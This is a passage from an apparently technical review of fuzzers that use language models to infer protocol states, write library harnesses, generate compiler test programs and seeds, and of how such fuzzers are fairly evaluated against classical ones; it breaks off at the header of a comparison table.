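ChatAFL relies on what the model learned about a protocol in training, which may be wrong or incomplete. A particular server may also not follow the standard. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine*, give the example of IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted connections. They count 17 state transitions in the standard and between 19 and 65 in each of four open-source implementations.

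Their tool, ProtocolGPT, therefore works out the states and transitions from the server's source code. GPT-4 accepted only 8,192 tokens at the time, and the code of the servers they tested ran from 85,000 to 5.6 million. ProtocolGPT finds the right parts of the code in several steps:

1. It searches the files for keywords from the standard, such as the names of messages, and keeps the directory with the most matches.
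2. It cuts the code into pieces along the boundaries of functions and data structures, and indexes them so that it can retrieve the relevant pieces for each question.
3. GPT-4 lists the message types and states that the code defines.
4. For each state in turn, GPT-4 lists the messages that lead out of it and the state that each leads to.
5. ProtocolGPT repeats the questions 20 times and keeps the answers that appear in more than 80% of the repeats.

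Across six protocols, 91% of the transitions that ProtocolGPT listed were correct, and it found 87% of the transitions that experts had identified in the code. For GPT-4 without the code, the figures were 36% and 24%. Without the plain keyword search, ProtocolGPT's figures fell to 50% and 32%.

Wei and colleagues then turned the inferred transitions into seed sessions for AFLNet. In 24-hour campaigns, AFLNet covered between 22% and 32% more code with these seeds than with seeds from four other ways of inferring the transitions. It also found two new vulnerabilities and 18 known ones, while the other seeds exposed only five known ones. But Wei and colleagues didn't compare ProtocolGPT with ChatAFL or with AFLNet's usual recorded sessions, so the gain over ordinary practice is unknown.

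Both new vulnerabilities were in Feng, an RTSP server for which ProtocolGPT had found only 12 of 22 transitions, its worst result. An incomplete map can evidently still be useful. Even with a correct map, AFLNet can't test everything. It doesn't have the keys for encrypted protocols, so it could only test what happens before the two sides agree on keys. In BGP, which routers use to exchange routes, some transitions are caused by events such as a route change, and messages alone can't trigger them.

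Maklad and colleagues built MultiFuzz, which keeps ChatAFL's three uses of a model but gives each to a small team of agents. The agents can look up passages from the RTSP standard, which a model first split into 445 short statements. When coverage stalls, one agent analyses the session so far, another looks for known vulnerabilities in Live555, and a third writes the next request.

All this made little difference. MultiFuzz covered an average of 2,940 branches across three 24-hour runs, against 2,913 for ChatAFL, and the best single run was one of ChatAFL's. The two fuzzers' state and transition counts also differed by no more than 3%. Maklad and colleagues tested only one server and reported neither a significance test nor any crashes. MultiFuzz also ran on newer models than ChatAFL, so the 1% difference in branches may not be due to the agents or the lookup.

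Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025) reduced the model's role further in *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations*. In their tool, Chatfume, the model picks the most important message types and writes a short Python program that produces random sequences of them. Each type has a list of possible successors, each with a probability. The user supplies a second program that fills in the contents of the messages. After 20,000 to 50,000 sequences, the model receives statistics on which messages caused timeouts or broken connections, and suggests adding or removing a type.

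In one-hour runs, Chatfume made 16 calls to the language model and used 5,980 tokens, while ChatAFL made 160 calls and used 216,596. Chatfume took an average of 1,543 seconds to find a first crash in one server for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. FUME, a fuzzer with a hand-written model of MQTT, took an average of 1,692 seconds.

Chatfume found 12 potential bugs in three programs, but eight of them were the same kind of mistake in one Modbus library, which didn't check that a message was long enough before reading it. Huang and colleagues didn't measure code coverage, so it isn't clear how much of the code the tests reached. In the published example of a generated program, the client follows its opening CONNECT with CONNACK in 70% of sessions, although only an MQTT server should send that reply. A fuzzer can tolerate such mistakes, and may even benefit from them, but they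 show that a program can run without following the protocol.

### Writing the code that calls a library

A harness for a library determines which functions the fuzzer can reach and in what order. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, illustrate this with zlib, a compression library. A model-written harness sets up a data stream and calls "deflate", the function that compresses it. The harness compiles and runs, and "deflate" counts as covered. But the harness never attaches the optional gzip header, so the code for handling the header's extra data never runs, however the fuzzer mutates the input bytes. To reach that code, the harness has to call a set-up function in gzip mode, then a function that attaches the header, and then "deflate".

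Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects and, as of 2026, has reported more than 50,000 bugs. Experts write the harness and build instructions for each project, which takes a lot of work, and the results break easily. In one study that Lyu and colleagues cite, 91,240 of 968,922 builds failed. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, also from Google, has a language model write the harnesses instead.

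PromptFuzz, a 2024 tool, gives a model a combination of library functions and has it write a harness that calls them. PromptFuzz discards the harness if it doesn't compile, fails when run or crashes during a short trial of fuzzing. It then mutates the combination, guided by which functions the remaining harnesses have covered. When Lyu and colleagues reran it, only 13% of 55,251 attempts passed these checks, and about half of those reached new code.

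FuzzAgent uses errors and coverage to revise a harness, where PromptFuzz mostly uses them to filter. It starts from nothing but the library's source code and assigns each job to a separate agent:

1. One agent writes a build script, runs it and corrects it using the error messages. Others collect example files and lists of useful keywords, mostly from related projects online.
2. Another agent writes a harness. If it doesn't compile, the errors go back to the agent for another attempt.
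3. A classical fuzzer runs the harness until it crashes, stops reaching new code or runs out of time.
4. If there is no crash, an agent examines coverage at five levels, from whole modules down to single branches. It picks a gap, reads the code to find the condition that blocks it and lists the library functions that could change that condition.
5. The harness-writing agent works out what those functions need: which objects to create first, which results to pass on, what order to follow and when to free memory. It then writes the next harness.

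For zlib, step 4 identifies the missing header as the cause and gives the function that attaches it. When Lyu and colleagues removed the coverage analysis, total coverage fell by 18%. In a separate test, they gave the model three random functions and asked for a harness that compiled. The average harness covered 4,585 branches with the instructions in step 5 and 2,248 without them. Compiling only shows that the types match, so many of the poorer harnesses probably passed arguments that failed the library's first checks.

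### Crashes that the harness causes

A faulty harness can crash a library that works correctly. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the harness passes an image to libaom, a video encoder, and uses the fuzzer's bytes to choose between two image formats. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it reserves 10,000 bytes for brightness and 2,500 for each of two colour layers. Those sizes are correct for the I420 format, but I444 needs 10,000 bytes for each layer. If the fuzzer picks I444, the encoder reads past the end of the reserved memory. The crash occurs deep inside libaom and looks like a bug in the encoder.

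PromptFuzz's short trial removes harnesses that crash on most inputs, but it can keep harnesses whose misuse of the library depends on a particular input. PromeFuzz, a 2025 tool, asks a model to judge each crash from a list of the functions active at the crash and a summary of how to use them. This fails in the libaom case because neither the list nor the summary includes the format the fuzzer picked or how much memory that format needs.

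FuzzAgent reproduces the crash with the smallest harness that still triggers it. It then reads the values in memory with a debugger and searches the code and documentation for the rule that applies to them. If the harness broke the rule, FuzzAgent uses the crash analysis to correct the next version of the harness. If the values were legal, it reports a library bug.

Lyu and colleagues compared FuzzAgent with five other systems on 20 C and C++ libraries. Every system that needed a model used DeepSeek V3.2. Coverage in this table is for the 15 libraries that every system could handle, while each system's bug count includes all the libraries it could handle.

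| System | Who writes the harness | Branches covered | Crashes reported as library bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | Model | 137,900 | 128 | 102 |
| PromptFuzz | Model | 92,909 | 89 | 5 |
| ProteusFuzz (extends PromeFuzz) | Model | 89,216 | 439 | 4 |
| PromeFuzz | Model | 88,266 | 316 | 1 |
| OSS-Fuzz | People | 81,757 | not given | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | Model | 53,159 | not given | 0 |

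A developer would have had to read 316 of PromeFuzz's reports to find one bug. Four in five of FuzzAgent's reports were real bugs, and the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. Nearly half of the 102 were in two video libraries, libaom and libvpx. Seven of the 21 in libaom can also be triggered through the library's own command-line tools, so a faulty harness did not cause those seven. FuzzAgent spent an average of $3.17 per library on the model and needed no manual set-up, while PromptFuzz took a person about eight hours to set up for each new library.

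The comparison has some weaknesses. FuzzAgent's developers ran all the systems themselves, although three of them had also developed PromptFuzz and so knew it well. They report 73% more coverage than PromptFuzz, but that figure counts libraries PromptFuzz can't handle as zero. On the 15 libraries that both can handle, the lead is 48%. On OpenSSL, a large encryption library that isn't among the 15, OSS-Fuzz's human-written harnesses covered about twice as much as FuzzAgent's. OSS-Fuzz's harnesses found no new bugs, which is unsurprising because Google already runs them continuously.

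Results from model-written harnesses vary a lot between attempts. PromeFuzz's developers reported 22% more coverage than PromptFuzz from one round of harness writing per library, but Lyu and colleagues measured 5% less over five rounds.

A better model helps with both coverage and crash analysis. Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2 raised FuzzAgent's coverage by 18%, and the new model correctly rejected 14 of 20 false reports that had slipped through before. Lyu and colleagues dropped six other reports after hearing from the maintainers. One was a harness error that the researchers had missed, but in the other five the maintainers either considered the behaviour normal or put off dealing with it. In one of these, a video library ran out of memory on a huge image. The maintainers considered this normal because the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, but they hadn't documented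 that expectation, so reading the code could not have settled whether it was a bug.

### From sessions to conversations

These tools divide the work similarly, with the model supplying structure and order, which take few calls, and ordinary code generating test cases in bulk. Chatfume sent between 1.6 and 3.3 million test cases an hour to one MQTT server, all from short programs the model had written. FuzzAgent made an average of 26 attempts at a harness per library in a 24-hour run, and a classical fuzzer did the fuzzing. This division works because sending a mutated message takes almost no computation. It would save much less with agents, because every message an agent reads requires another model call.

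The ordering problem carries over better. An agent, like a server, responds to a message in light of the earlier ones. An instruction to pay an invoice may be harmless at the start of a conversation and costly once another agent has approved the budget. Sessions between stateful programs are therefore the closest case in ordinary software to conversations between agents, and fuzzers already exist for groups of cooperating servers too. AFLNet's three-part split suggests testing such a conversation by letting it run to a chosen point, changing one message and watching the rest. The tester would still have to choose which faults to put in that message.

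AFLNet returns to a state by sending the same opening messages again, which may not work with agents that sample their words. A tester could instead save each agent's transcript and memory and restart from the copy, if the tester can also restore the tools and files the agents use.

Agents also don't attach response codes to their replies, so the tester has to define the states. Convenient labels can easily inflate the count, as with the 14 "states" of a four-state protocol. In a multi-agent application, the code that passes messages between the roles may fix who can speak when, and a tool like ProtocolGPT could extract that order, but an agent population may have no such code.

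A problem like the libaom crash could also arise in agent testing. If a tester gives an agent a tool result that no real tool could return, the resulting failure may not be evidence of a fault in the agents. Before reporting a failure, the tester would need to check whether an impossible tool result caused it, much as FuzzAgent checks whether the harness broke the library's rules.

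## Calling the model rarely: written generators, starting inputs and hard-to-reach code

Like the protocol and library fuzzers, some compiler fuzzers use ordinary code to write most of their tests. They call the model only before the campaign begins, or again when the fuzzer stops making progress. Other tools use the model to work out how to reach one piece of code that the fuzzer keeps missing.

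### Half a million functions, joined without the model

*Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) describes LegoFuzz, a fuzzer for C compilers that works in two phases. In the offline phase, a model fills a database with short C functions. In the online phase, ordinary code joins those functions into long programs without calling the model.

The offline phase goes as follows:

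1. LegoFuzz takes about 1.04 million C functions from a public collection that draws on 146 open-source projects, including Linux, Redis and Nginx.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each one as a single function that takes numbers, returns a number and doesn't depend on the rest of its project. One original, for example, adds a character to a buffer and calls a helper function to enlarge the buffer. The model moves the buffer's definition inside the function and replaces the helper with a standard memory call.
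3. LegoFuzz compiles each result and drops those that fail, for instance because the model's answer broke off in the middle.
4. It runs the remaining functions on random inputs, with detectors for memory errors and undefined behaviour switched on, and keeps only the inputs that raise no alarm.
5. For every input it keeps, it records the output and the values of the variables at each line.

This left 553,246 functions, just over half the original number, averaging 30 lines each. The model calls cost $394 in total. Ni and Li start from existing code because models that write C from scratch tend to repeat the patterns in their training data. Rewriting also makes far more of the existing code usable. Creal, an earlier tool that extracts functions from real projects without a model, could use only about 5% of them.

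The recorded values are what make the online phase possible. Suppose LegoFuzz starts with a function that it calls with d = 1 and e = 2, and one line of that function uses d. The database also holds a function, func1, that returns 2 when its inputs are 1 and 0. LegoFuzz can then replace d with

func1(d, e − 2) − 1

With the known values, this becomes func1(1, 0) − 1 = 2 − 1 = 1, as before. The program's result is unchanged, but the two functions now depend on each other, so the compiler can no longer treat them separately. LegoFuzz also links functions through shared variables. For example, if a shared variable g holds 4, LegoFuzz can write e as g − 2.

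After about 100 rounds of such replacements, the program is typically thousands of lines long. It is still valid because each function runs only on inputs that LegoFuzz has already checked. LegoFuzz can therefore use it for differential testing, compiling it with GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang) at five optimisation levels and comparing the results.

LegoFuzz built 10,000 programs in 193 seconds. Ni and Li found that Fuzz4All and WhiteFox, which have a model write every program, took 12,121 and 28,284 seconds respectively to build the same number. The speedup is smaller in actual testing, because compiling one of LegoFuzz's long programs can take several seconds.

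Ni and Li reported 66 bugs, 23 in GCC and 43 in LLVM. Eight duplicated other people's reports. Developers confirmed the other 58 as new and have fixed 56 of them. Of the 66 bugs, 36 were compiler crashes and 30 were miscompilations, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code. One of the GCC miscompilations comes from code that has been in the compiler since at least 2006.

### Why short programs had found no miscompilations

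Ni and Li examined the GCC and LLVM bugs that Fuzz4All and WhiteFox had reported and found no miscompilations. Fuzz4All's crash oracle could not have detected any. But a better oracle would not have helped much, because most of Fuzz4All's programs didn't compile, and some of those that compiled had errors such as writing past the end of an array.

The programs were also short, averaging 18 lines for Fuzz4All and 21 for WhiteFox. Optimisers work on combinations of features, such as a loop that calls a function which changes a shared variable, and 20 lines leave little room for these.

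The best evidence that length matters comes from LegoFuzz's database. Ni and Li tested the compilers with the functions one at a time and found no bugs, even though the functions were valid. Joining them into programs exposed all 66. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two tests may not have been equally long and a joined program contains far more code than a single function. But the difference in coverage was fairly small. In GCC, 10,000 single functions covered 33.3% of the lines and 10,000 joined programs covered 39.5%. Single functions could therefore reach most of the compiler code that the joined programs ran, which suggests that many of the bugs depend on how features combine rather than on reaching new lines.

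Lengthening programs beyond 100 rounds of joining hardly raised coverage, and in GCC coverage fell. A larger database and a better model both helped. Functions rewritten by Qwen2.5 Coder, an open model for code, gave higher coverage than those rewritten by GPT-4o-mini.

### Models that write mutators

A model can also write mutators, which are small programs that each make one kind of change to a seed. Once a mutator works, the fuzzer can apply it to any number of seeds, using almost no compute for each.

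MetaMut, a 2024 tool for testing C compilers, has a model pair an action, such as "add", with a part of a program, such as an expression, and write a mutator, which is code that makes that change. According to *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025), MetaMut covered 5.4% more code than the leading fuzzers that build programs from scratch and 6.1% more than the leading mutation-based ones. It also found three times as many distinct crashes. Unlike Fuzz4All, it needs no GPU during the campaign. But *Mut4All* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MetaMut's developers spent more than two weeks repairing and refining just 68 mutators.

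Their own tool, Mut4All, automates that work and takes its ideas from old bug reports. It uses three agents:

1. One agent reads a report, picks out the language feature that seems to have caused the trouble and describes a mutator for it, with an example of a program before and after the change.
2. Another agent writes the mutator. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its model on a small set of mutators written by people, partly because models often use outdated functions for editing code.
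3. A third agent tries the mutator on programs from old bug reports and uses any error messages to repair it, until it works or the agent runs out of attempts.

In one case, an old report described a Rust compiler bug involving a structure that holds a value of any type T. From this, the model devised a mutator that replaces T with a pair of values, (T, T). A program changed by this mutator made the compiler fail an internal check, and the developers confirmed the bug was new.

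Mut4All produced 722 working mutators from 500 bug reports for Rust and 500 for C++, at about $0.08 per mutator, not counting the fine-tuning. Another 400 reports yielded 283 more, almost the same rate, so additional reports were still supplying new ideas. Using the full set, Wang and colleagues reported 100 bugs in four compilers. Developers have confirmed 61 as new, 44 in Rust compilers and 17 in C++ compilers.

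Mut4All's advantage over other fuzzers was also mainly in Rust. It triggered 117 crashes that none of the others found, and 104 of these were in Rust compilers. Csmith and its successors have tested C and C++ compilers for more than a decade, which may have left fewer easy bugs there. Mut4All converts a bug report into a rule that the fuzzer can reuse without the model, whereas FuzzGPT, described earlier, put old bugs in the prompt for each new program.

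### Models that write the whole generator

A language model often knows the format of an image, video or other binary file but can't reliably write its bytes. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) presents G2Fuzz, which asks the model for a program that writes the file. A classical fuzzer then mutates the files' bytes. If the fuzzer finds no new path for a long time, G2Fuzz combines the generators' features into more complex generators. This approach reduced the cost of the model from $15.16 in a baseline setting to $0.124. Its developers tried G2Fuzz on 34 formats, including JPEG, TIFF and MP4.

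Writing a good generator in one attempt is hard when the format has many rules. *ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) therefore has the model improve one in small steps, starting with a Python program that writes random text. In each round, the model edits the current generators in three ways: it joins the beginning of one to the end of another, cuts one off at a random point and completes it, or deletes some lines and rewrites them. ELFuzz runs the results, discards those that don't work or are weaker than the generators they came from, and keeps the group that together covers the most code.

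To do this, ELFuzz has to compare which lines each generator covers, and not just how many. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a 13-line function that checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced:

- a generator that writes only opening brackets covers 6 lines
- a generator that writes closing brackets and asterisks covers 11 lines
- together, the two cover 12 lines

Ranking the generators by how many lines they reach would discard the generator of opening brackets, although it reaches a line that the other misses. The thirteenth line runs only when a closing bracket follows an opening one. Neither generator can produce such text, but combining them might create a generator that can.

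Chen and colleagues tested ELFuzz on seven programs. It covered up to 418.5% more code than the best earlier techniques and triggered up to 216.7% more of the bugs that the researchers had planted. Both figures come from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain is smaller. ELFuzz also found five bugs in a 14-day campaign on cvc5, one of the formula solvers that Fuzz4All also tested. The developers had already fixed two of them by the time Chen and colleagues reported their findings.

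The model is used only before the main campaign starts. The finished generator then supplies seeds to AFL++. Because it is an ordinary Python program, a tester can read and extend it.

### From compiler source to test programs

A general-purpose generator may never produce the particular combination of operations that some code requires. Deep-learning compilers, which translate neural networks into efficient machine code, contain many optimisations that run only on such combinations. One in PyTorch applies only if a program swaps the last two dimensions of an array with at least three dimensions and passes the result directly to a certain type of layer. PyTorch has thousands of operations, so a fuzzer is unlikely to produce this sequence by chance. Coverage helps little, because the coverage from a program that uses the right layer doesn't indicate which operation has to come before it.

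The conditions are in the compiler's source code, however, and a language model can read them. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WHITEFOX*, divide this work between two models:

1. GPT-4 reads the code of one optimisation and describes, in a mixture of English and simplified code, what a program must contain to trigger it. It does this once for each optimisation.
2. The cheaper StarCoder writes test programs from the description in batches of ten.
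3. A line that WhiteFox has added to each optimisation's code records whether a test triggered it.
4. Successful tests become examples in later prompts. WhiteFox chooses among them with the same kind of random draw that TitanFuzz uses to choose its cuts, so it favours examples that have led to further successes.

Giving StarCoder the source code directly worked less well. The code is long, and it refers to internal parts of the compiler that never appear in a user's program.

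WhiteFox exercised up to eight times as many optimisations as earlier fuzzers. It found 101 bugs in three deep-learning compilers, and the developers confirmed 92 as new. WhiteFox calls its expensive model rarely, but StarCoder still writes every test, which explains why WhiteFox was the slowest tool in Ni and Li's timings.

### Starting inputs for a chosen function

Directed fuzzers try to reach a function that the tester has chosen, perhaps because a developer has just changed it. They analyse which functions call which others and favour seeds that get closer to the target. But the analysis may find no route to the target if the program decides only at run time which function to call. Even a fuzzer that reaches the right function may not trigger the bug, which can depend on several conditions being true at once.

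*SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fuzzer unchanged and improves its seeds. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 starts from the target function, searches the project's code for ways to reach it, and writes a report on the route and the conditions along the way. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then writes Python scripts that produce suitable files. The system runs the target on these files and returns any error messages to the model for up to ten rounds. The resulting files can serve as seeds for any mutation-based fuzzer.

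Zhu and colleagues tried this on 23 known bugs from the Magma benchmark, with ten 24-hour runs for each set-up. When they added SeedSmith's files to the standard seeds, AFL++ triggered the bugs 11.5 times as fast and AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, 14.7 times as fast (geometric means). Nearly all of the gain for AFL++ comes from five bugs that SeedSmith's files triggered before any mutation. Zhu and colleagues count each of these as taking one second, so a bug that AFL++ had failed to trigger in 24 hours with the standard seeds alone counts as 86,400 times as fast. For the other 15 bugs that AFL++ triggered with either set of seeds, the published times give an average speedup of only about 1.2. The one-second figure also leaves out the time spent preparing the seeds, which averaged 11 minutes per bug. Including it would reduce the overall speedup for AFL++ from 11.5 to a little under three.

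On 115 bugs from real projects, SeedSmith's files raised the number that AFL++ triggered from 26 to 38, and the number that the directed fuzzer AFLRun triggered from 37 to 44. Neither fuzzer triggered 16 of these bugs when it used the standard seeds. For bugs that AFL++ triggered both with and without SeedSmith, it was about 1.5 times as fast with SeedSmith, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The model's help therefore matters mainly for bugs that the fuzzer would otherwise miss.

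All these bugs were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. SeedSmith was also given the target function. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug-finding systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, was a harder test. There, Zhu and colleagues paired SeedSmith with a component that confirmed the target functions. SeedSmith's seeds triggered 20 targets without fuzzing and helped fuzzers reach seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, four of which no other team found.

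### When more computing time finds nothing

SeedSmith's agents finish before fuzzing starts, while those of Gondar, a tool for Java programs, work alongside the fuzzer. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested how far Jazzer, a classical fuzzer, could get with more computing time. They collected 54 vulnerabilities from 22 projects, all involving sensitive operations such as opening a file or running a system command. Jazzer reports when an input misuses such an operation.

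Jazzer triggered eight of the vulnerabilities with 3 cores for 12 hours per target, and again triggered eight with 50 cores for 24 hours. The larger run reached the sensitive operation in 29 cases rather than 26, but still couldn't produce an input that misused it in the three additional cases. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, reports in its account of the same work, *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, that half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

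Gondar has separate agents for reaching an operation and for misusing it:

1. An analysis tool lists all the sensitive operations in the program. Simple checks and a model remove those that look harmless or unreachable, which cuts thousands of candidates to a few hundred.
2. An exploration agent reads the code on the way to each remaining operation and writes inputs that should reach it.
3. When an input does reach an operation, an exploitation agent receives it together with details of the run. It then revises the input until Jazzer reports a misuse or the agent gives up.
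4. Jazzer runs throughout. It receives everything the agents write, including their failed attempts, and mutates it further.

The cost and results depend heavily on the model:

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities triggered, out of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open model | 35 | $392 |
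| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |

The agents and the fuzzer found seven of the vulnerabilities only by working together. In one case, an agent wrote an archive file with almost the right structure, and Jazzer made the final change by mutating it, so a model's failed attempts can be useful seeds.

Gondar's developers assembled the test set themselves. It includes 19 published vulnerabilities, which the models may have seen in training, and 15 that the developers planted, which the models probably had not seen. An early version of Gondar also found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects during the AI Cyber Challenge.

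Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, shows that even a long-running, well-maintained fuzzer can benefit from a language model. It has tested the Linux kernel since 2016 and reported more than 14,000 findings. It already has exact descriptions of the kernel's interfaces, so it doesn't need a model to learn the input format. *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026), an abstract for a talk at a Linux conference in October 2026, describes using a model to write short programs meant to reach parts of the kernel that syzkaller rarely reaches. Syzkaller then uses these programs as seeds.

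In early experiments, this raised coverage of the kernel's USB code from 12% to 19%. With the new seeds, syzkaller found more than 150 new bugs across the kernel that Nogikh and Wang could reproduce. In a separate test, they randomly picked 500 places that syzkaller had never reached, and the model's programs reached about 16% of them. The abstract doesn't give the cost or the number of bugs syzkaller would have found in the same time without the new seeds. But after ten years of fuzzing, a little more fuzzing without the new seeds is unlikely to have raised the USB coverage by more than half.

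### When each design pays

Having a model write generators or reusable pieces of code is worthwhile when a campaign needs a huge number of tests. LegoFuzz's 1.04 million functions cost about $394 to generate, or roughly $0.0004 each. If the model had to write 100 new functions for every test program, each program would cost about 4 cents at that price, and a million programs would cost about $38,000. LegoFuzz can build a million programs from its database of functions with no further model costs.

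Having the model reason directly about a target costs much more per use. SeedSmith spent an average of $5.28 on each Magma bug. Gondar's comparison with Jazzer implies about 5 cents per hour for one processor core, so $5.28 would buy roughly 100 hours of classical fuzzing. SeedSmith is therefore poor value for a bug that AFL++ would find within a day anyway, but an extra 100 hours of fuzzing may not find a bug that depends on several exact conditions, as Jazzer's larger run suggests.

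It therefore makes sense to run the fuzzer alone first and call the model only for what it fails to reach, as G2Fuzz and syzkaller do. Coverage levelled off early in Gondar's targets, so the fuzzer may not need to run alone for long. A tester with only a few important functions to check could reasonably use the fuzzer and the model together from the start.

A written generator would save very few model calls when testing agents. If one run of a multi-agent application takes 200 model calls, using one more to write the opening task adds half a percent. The generator might still be worth having because testers can read it and see which cases it leaves out. LegoFuzz's method of joining pieces would be difficult to copy, since it relies on a function always returning the same value for the same input.

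WhiteFox's approach looks easier to adapt. Some behaviours in a multi-agent application, such as handing a decision to a person when two agents disagree, may be as hard to trigger as a rare compiler optimisation. A model could read the agents' instructions and the code connecting them, describe what would trigger the behaviour, and write suitable tasks. A log entry would record whether the behaviour occurred. In an agent population, the tester may not have access to other owners' instructions and would have to rely on observed behaviour.

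## Do model-guided fuzzers find more than classical ones?

Developers of model-guided fuzzers usually report that their tools beat classical ones, but the result depends on which classical fuzzer they compare against. The best evidence comes from compilers, because several teams have compared fuzzers on GCC and LLVM. Kitten, a simple classical mutator, found more bugs than the model-guided Fuzz4All. FunFuzz, a later model-guided fuzzer, found about as many as Kitten, and did much better when it started from Kitten's seeds.

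### Rules for comparing fuzzers

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether such problems matter in practice, they spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing AFL with AFLFast, its improved version, on five programs. The winner, or the size of the win, changed with the set-up:

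- In one run on nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three in five of the papers seem to have compared single runs.
- On gif2png, an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, the counts were 39 and 52.
- AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file. When it started from a small non-empty one, it found 24, and AFL found 23.
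- AFLFast generally did better on three tools for handling compiled programs, but it had no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs.

Klees and colleagues therefore recommend running several campaigns per fuzzer, each at least 24 hours long, comparing the results with a statistical test, trying more than one set of seeds, and using a varied set of programs that all researchers share.

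Klees and colleagues also recommend counting bugs instead of crashing inputs, because thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug. AFL treats two crashes as different if the inputs took different paths through the code. By that rule, the campaigns on cxxfilt, a tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs, produced 57,142 "unique" crashes. When Klees and colleagues applied every later patch to cxxfilt and checked which crashes each one fixed, they found that nine patches fixed them all. Grouping crashes by the functions that were active at the time worked better, but it still split a single bug into about 46 groups on average and sometimes put different bugs in the same group.

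Language models make it harder to give two fuzzers an equal budget. A model may need a data-centre GPU, while a classical fuzzer runs on an ordinary processor, so running each for 24 hours does not use the same amount of computing. Giving both the same number of test inputs ignores the classical fuzzer's main advantage, its speed. Most comparisons give both the same running time, which suits a tester who has a deadline and already owns the GPU.

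It is just as hard to give both fuzzers equal starting material. A code model was trained on millions of programs. If the classical fuzzer starts from an empty file, the comparison measures the value of having seen existing code as well as that of the model.

### Why more coverage may not mean more bugs

Of the 32 papers, 14 used code coverage to judge fuzzers. Coverage is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to sort crashes, but running a line is only the first step towards exposing a bug in it. If a line divides 100 by x − 7, any value of x covers the line, but only 7 makes it fail. After a fuzzer covers the line, running it again with other values doesn't increase the line's coverage, so coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer towards 7.

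Klees and colleagues warn that the correlation between coverage and bugs may be weak, whereas a report cited by Manès and colleagues found a close link. Both can be right. Coverage and the number of bugs found both rise during a campaign, so they correlate, but a fuzzer that covers more code than another doesn't necessarily find more bugs. For example, LegoFuzz's short functions covered five-sixths as much of GCC as its long programs did but exposed none of the bugs.

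Comparisons that report both measures are therefore worth more than those that report only coverage, as Fuzz4All's comparison with classical fuzzers did.

### Kitten: recombining a compiler's own tests

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Compiler Testing* that Csmith is the wrong baseline for judging a learned program generator. Csmith uses only part of the C language so that it can detect when a compiler silently produces wrong code. A generator that only looks for crashes can use the whole language. GCC's developers have also run Csmith daily for years, so they have already fixed most of the bugs it can find. A new tool can therefore easily find more new crashes than Csmith.

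Tian and colleagues built Kitten as a fairer rival. It needs a collection of existing programs and a grammar for the language, and works as follows:

1. Kitten picks a program and uses the grammar to parse it into a tree, with branches for parts such as statements and expressions.
2. It mutates the tree. It may replace a branch with one of the same kind from another program, generate a new branch from the grammar, or nest a branch inside copies of itself. The result still has correct syntax.
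3. In other cases, it inserts, deletes or replaces a single word or symbol. This often breaks the syntax, which helps to test the compiler's parser.
4. It compiles the new program and records any crash or hang.

Kitten uses neither a language model nor coverage feedback. Tian and colleagues first compared it with DeepSmith and DeepFuzz, two program generators based on small neural networks that predate large language models. They trained both networks on GCC's test suite and gave Kitten the same programs as seeds.

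In 72 hours, Kitten crashed GCC 2,354 times and exposed 34 distinct bugs. DeepSmith caused 181 crashes, all from one bug, and DeepFuzz and Csmith caused none. Kitten also made the compiler hang 1,750 times, against three for DeepSmith, but Tian and colleagues had no automatic way to tell how many separate bugs caused the hangs. The result for DeepFuzz means little, because they could not reproduce its published performance.

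Kitten was also about ten times as fast as DeepSmith, but speed doesn't explain the whole gap. In its first hour, Kitten exposed more crash bugs and covered more new code than DeepSmith did in 72 hours, although DeepSmith wrote far more programs in that time. Csmith covered over four times as much new code as DeepSmith with less than 1% as many programs. Csmith's carefully constructed programs reached the optimiser, while most of DeepSmith's gains were in the code that reads the source text.

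Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Kitten*, repeated the comparison with Fuzz4All. They ran it in its default configuration on C and wrote an adapter for Rust. Kitten and Grammarinator, another classical fuzzer that works from a grammar, took their seeds from each compiler's own test suite, excluding any that already crashed the compiler. Each fuzzer ran three 24-hour campaigns per compiler, and the table gives the averages.

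| Compiler | Lines covered: Kitten | Lines covered: Grammarinator | Lines covered: Fuzz4All | Bugs: Kitten | Bugs: Grammarinator | Bugs: Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
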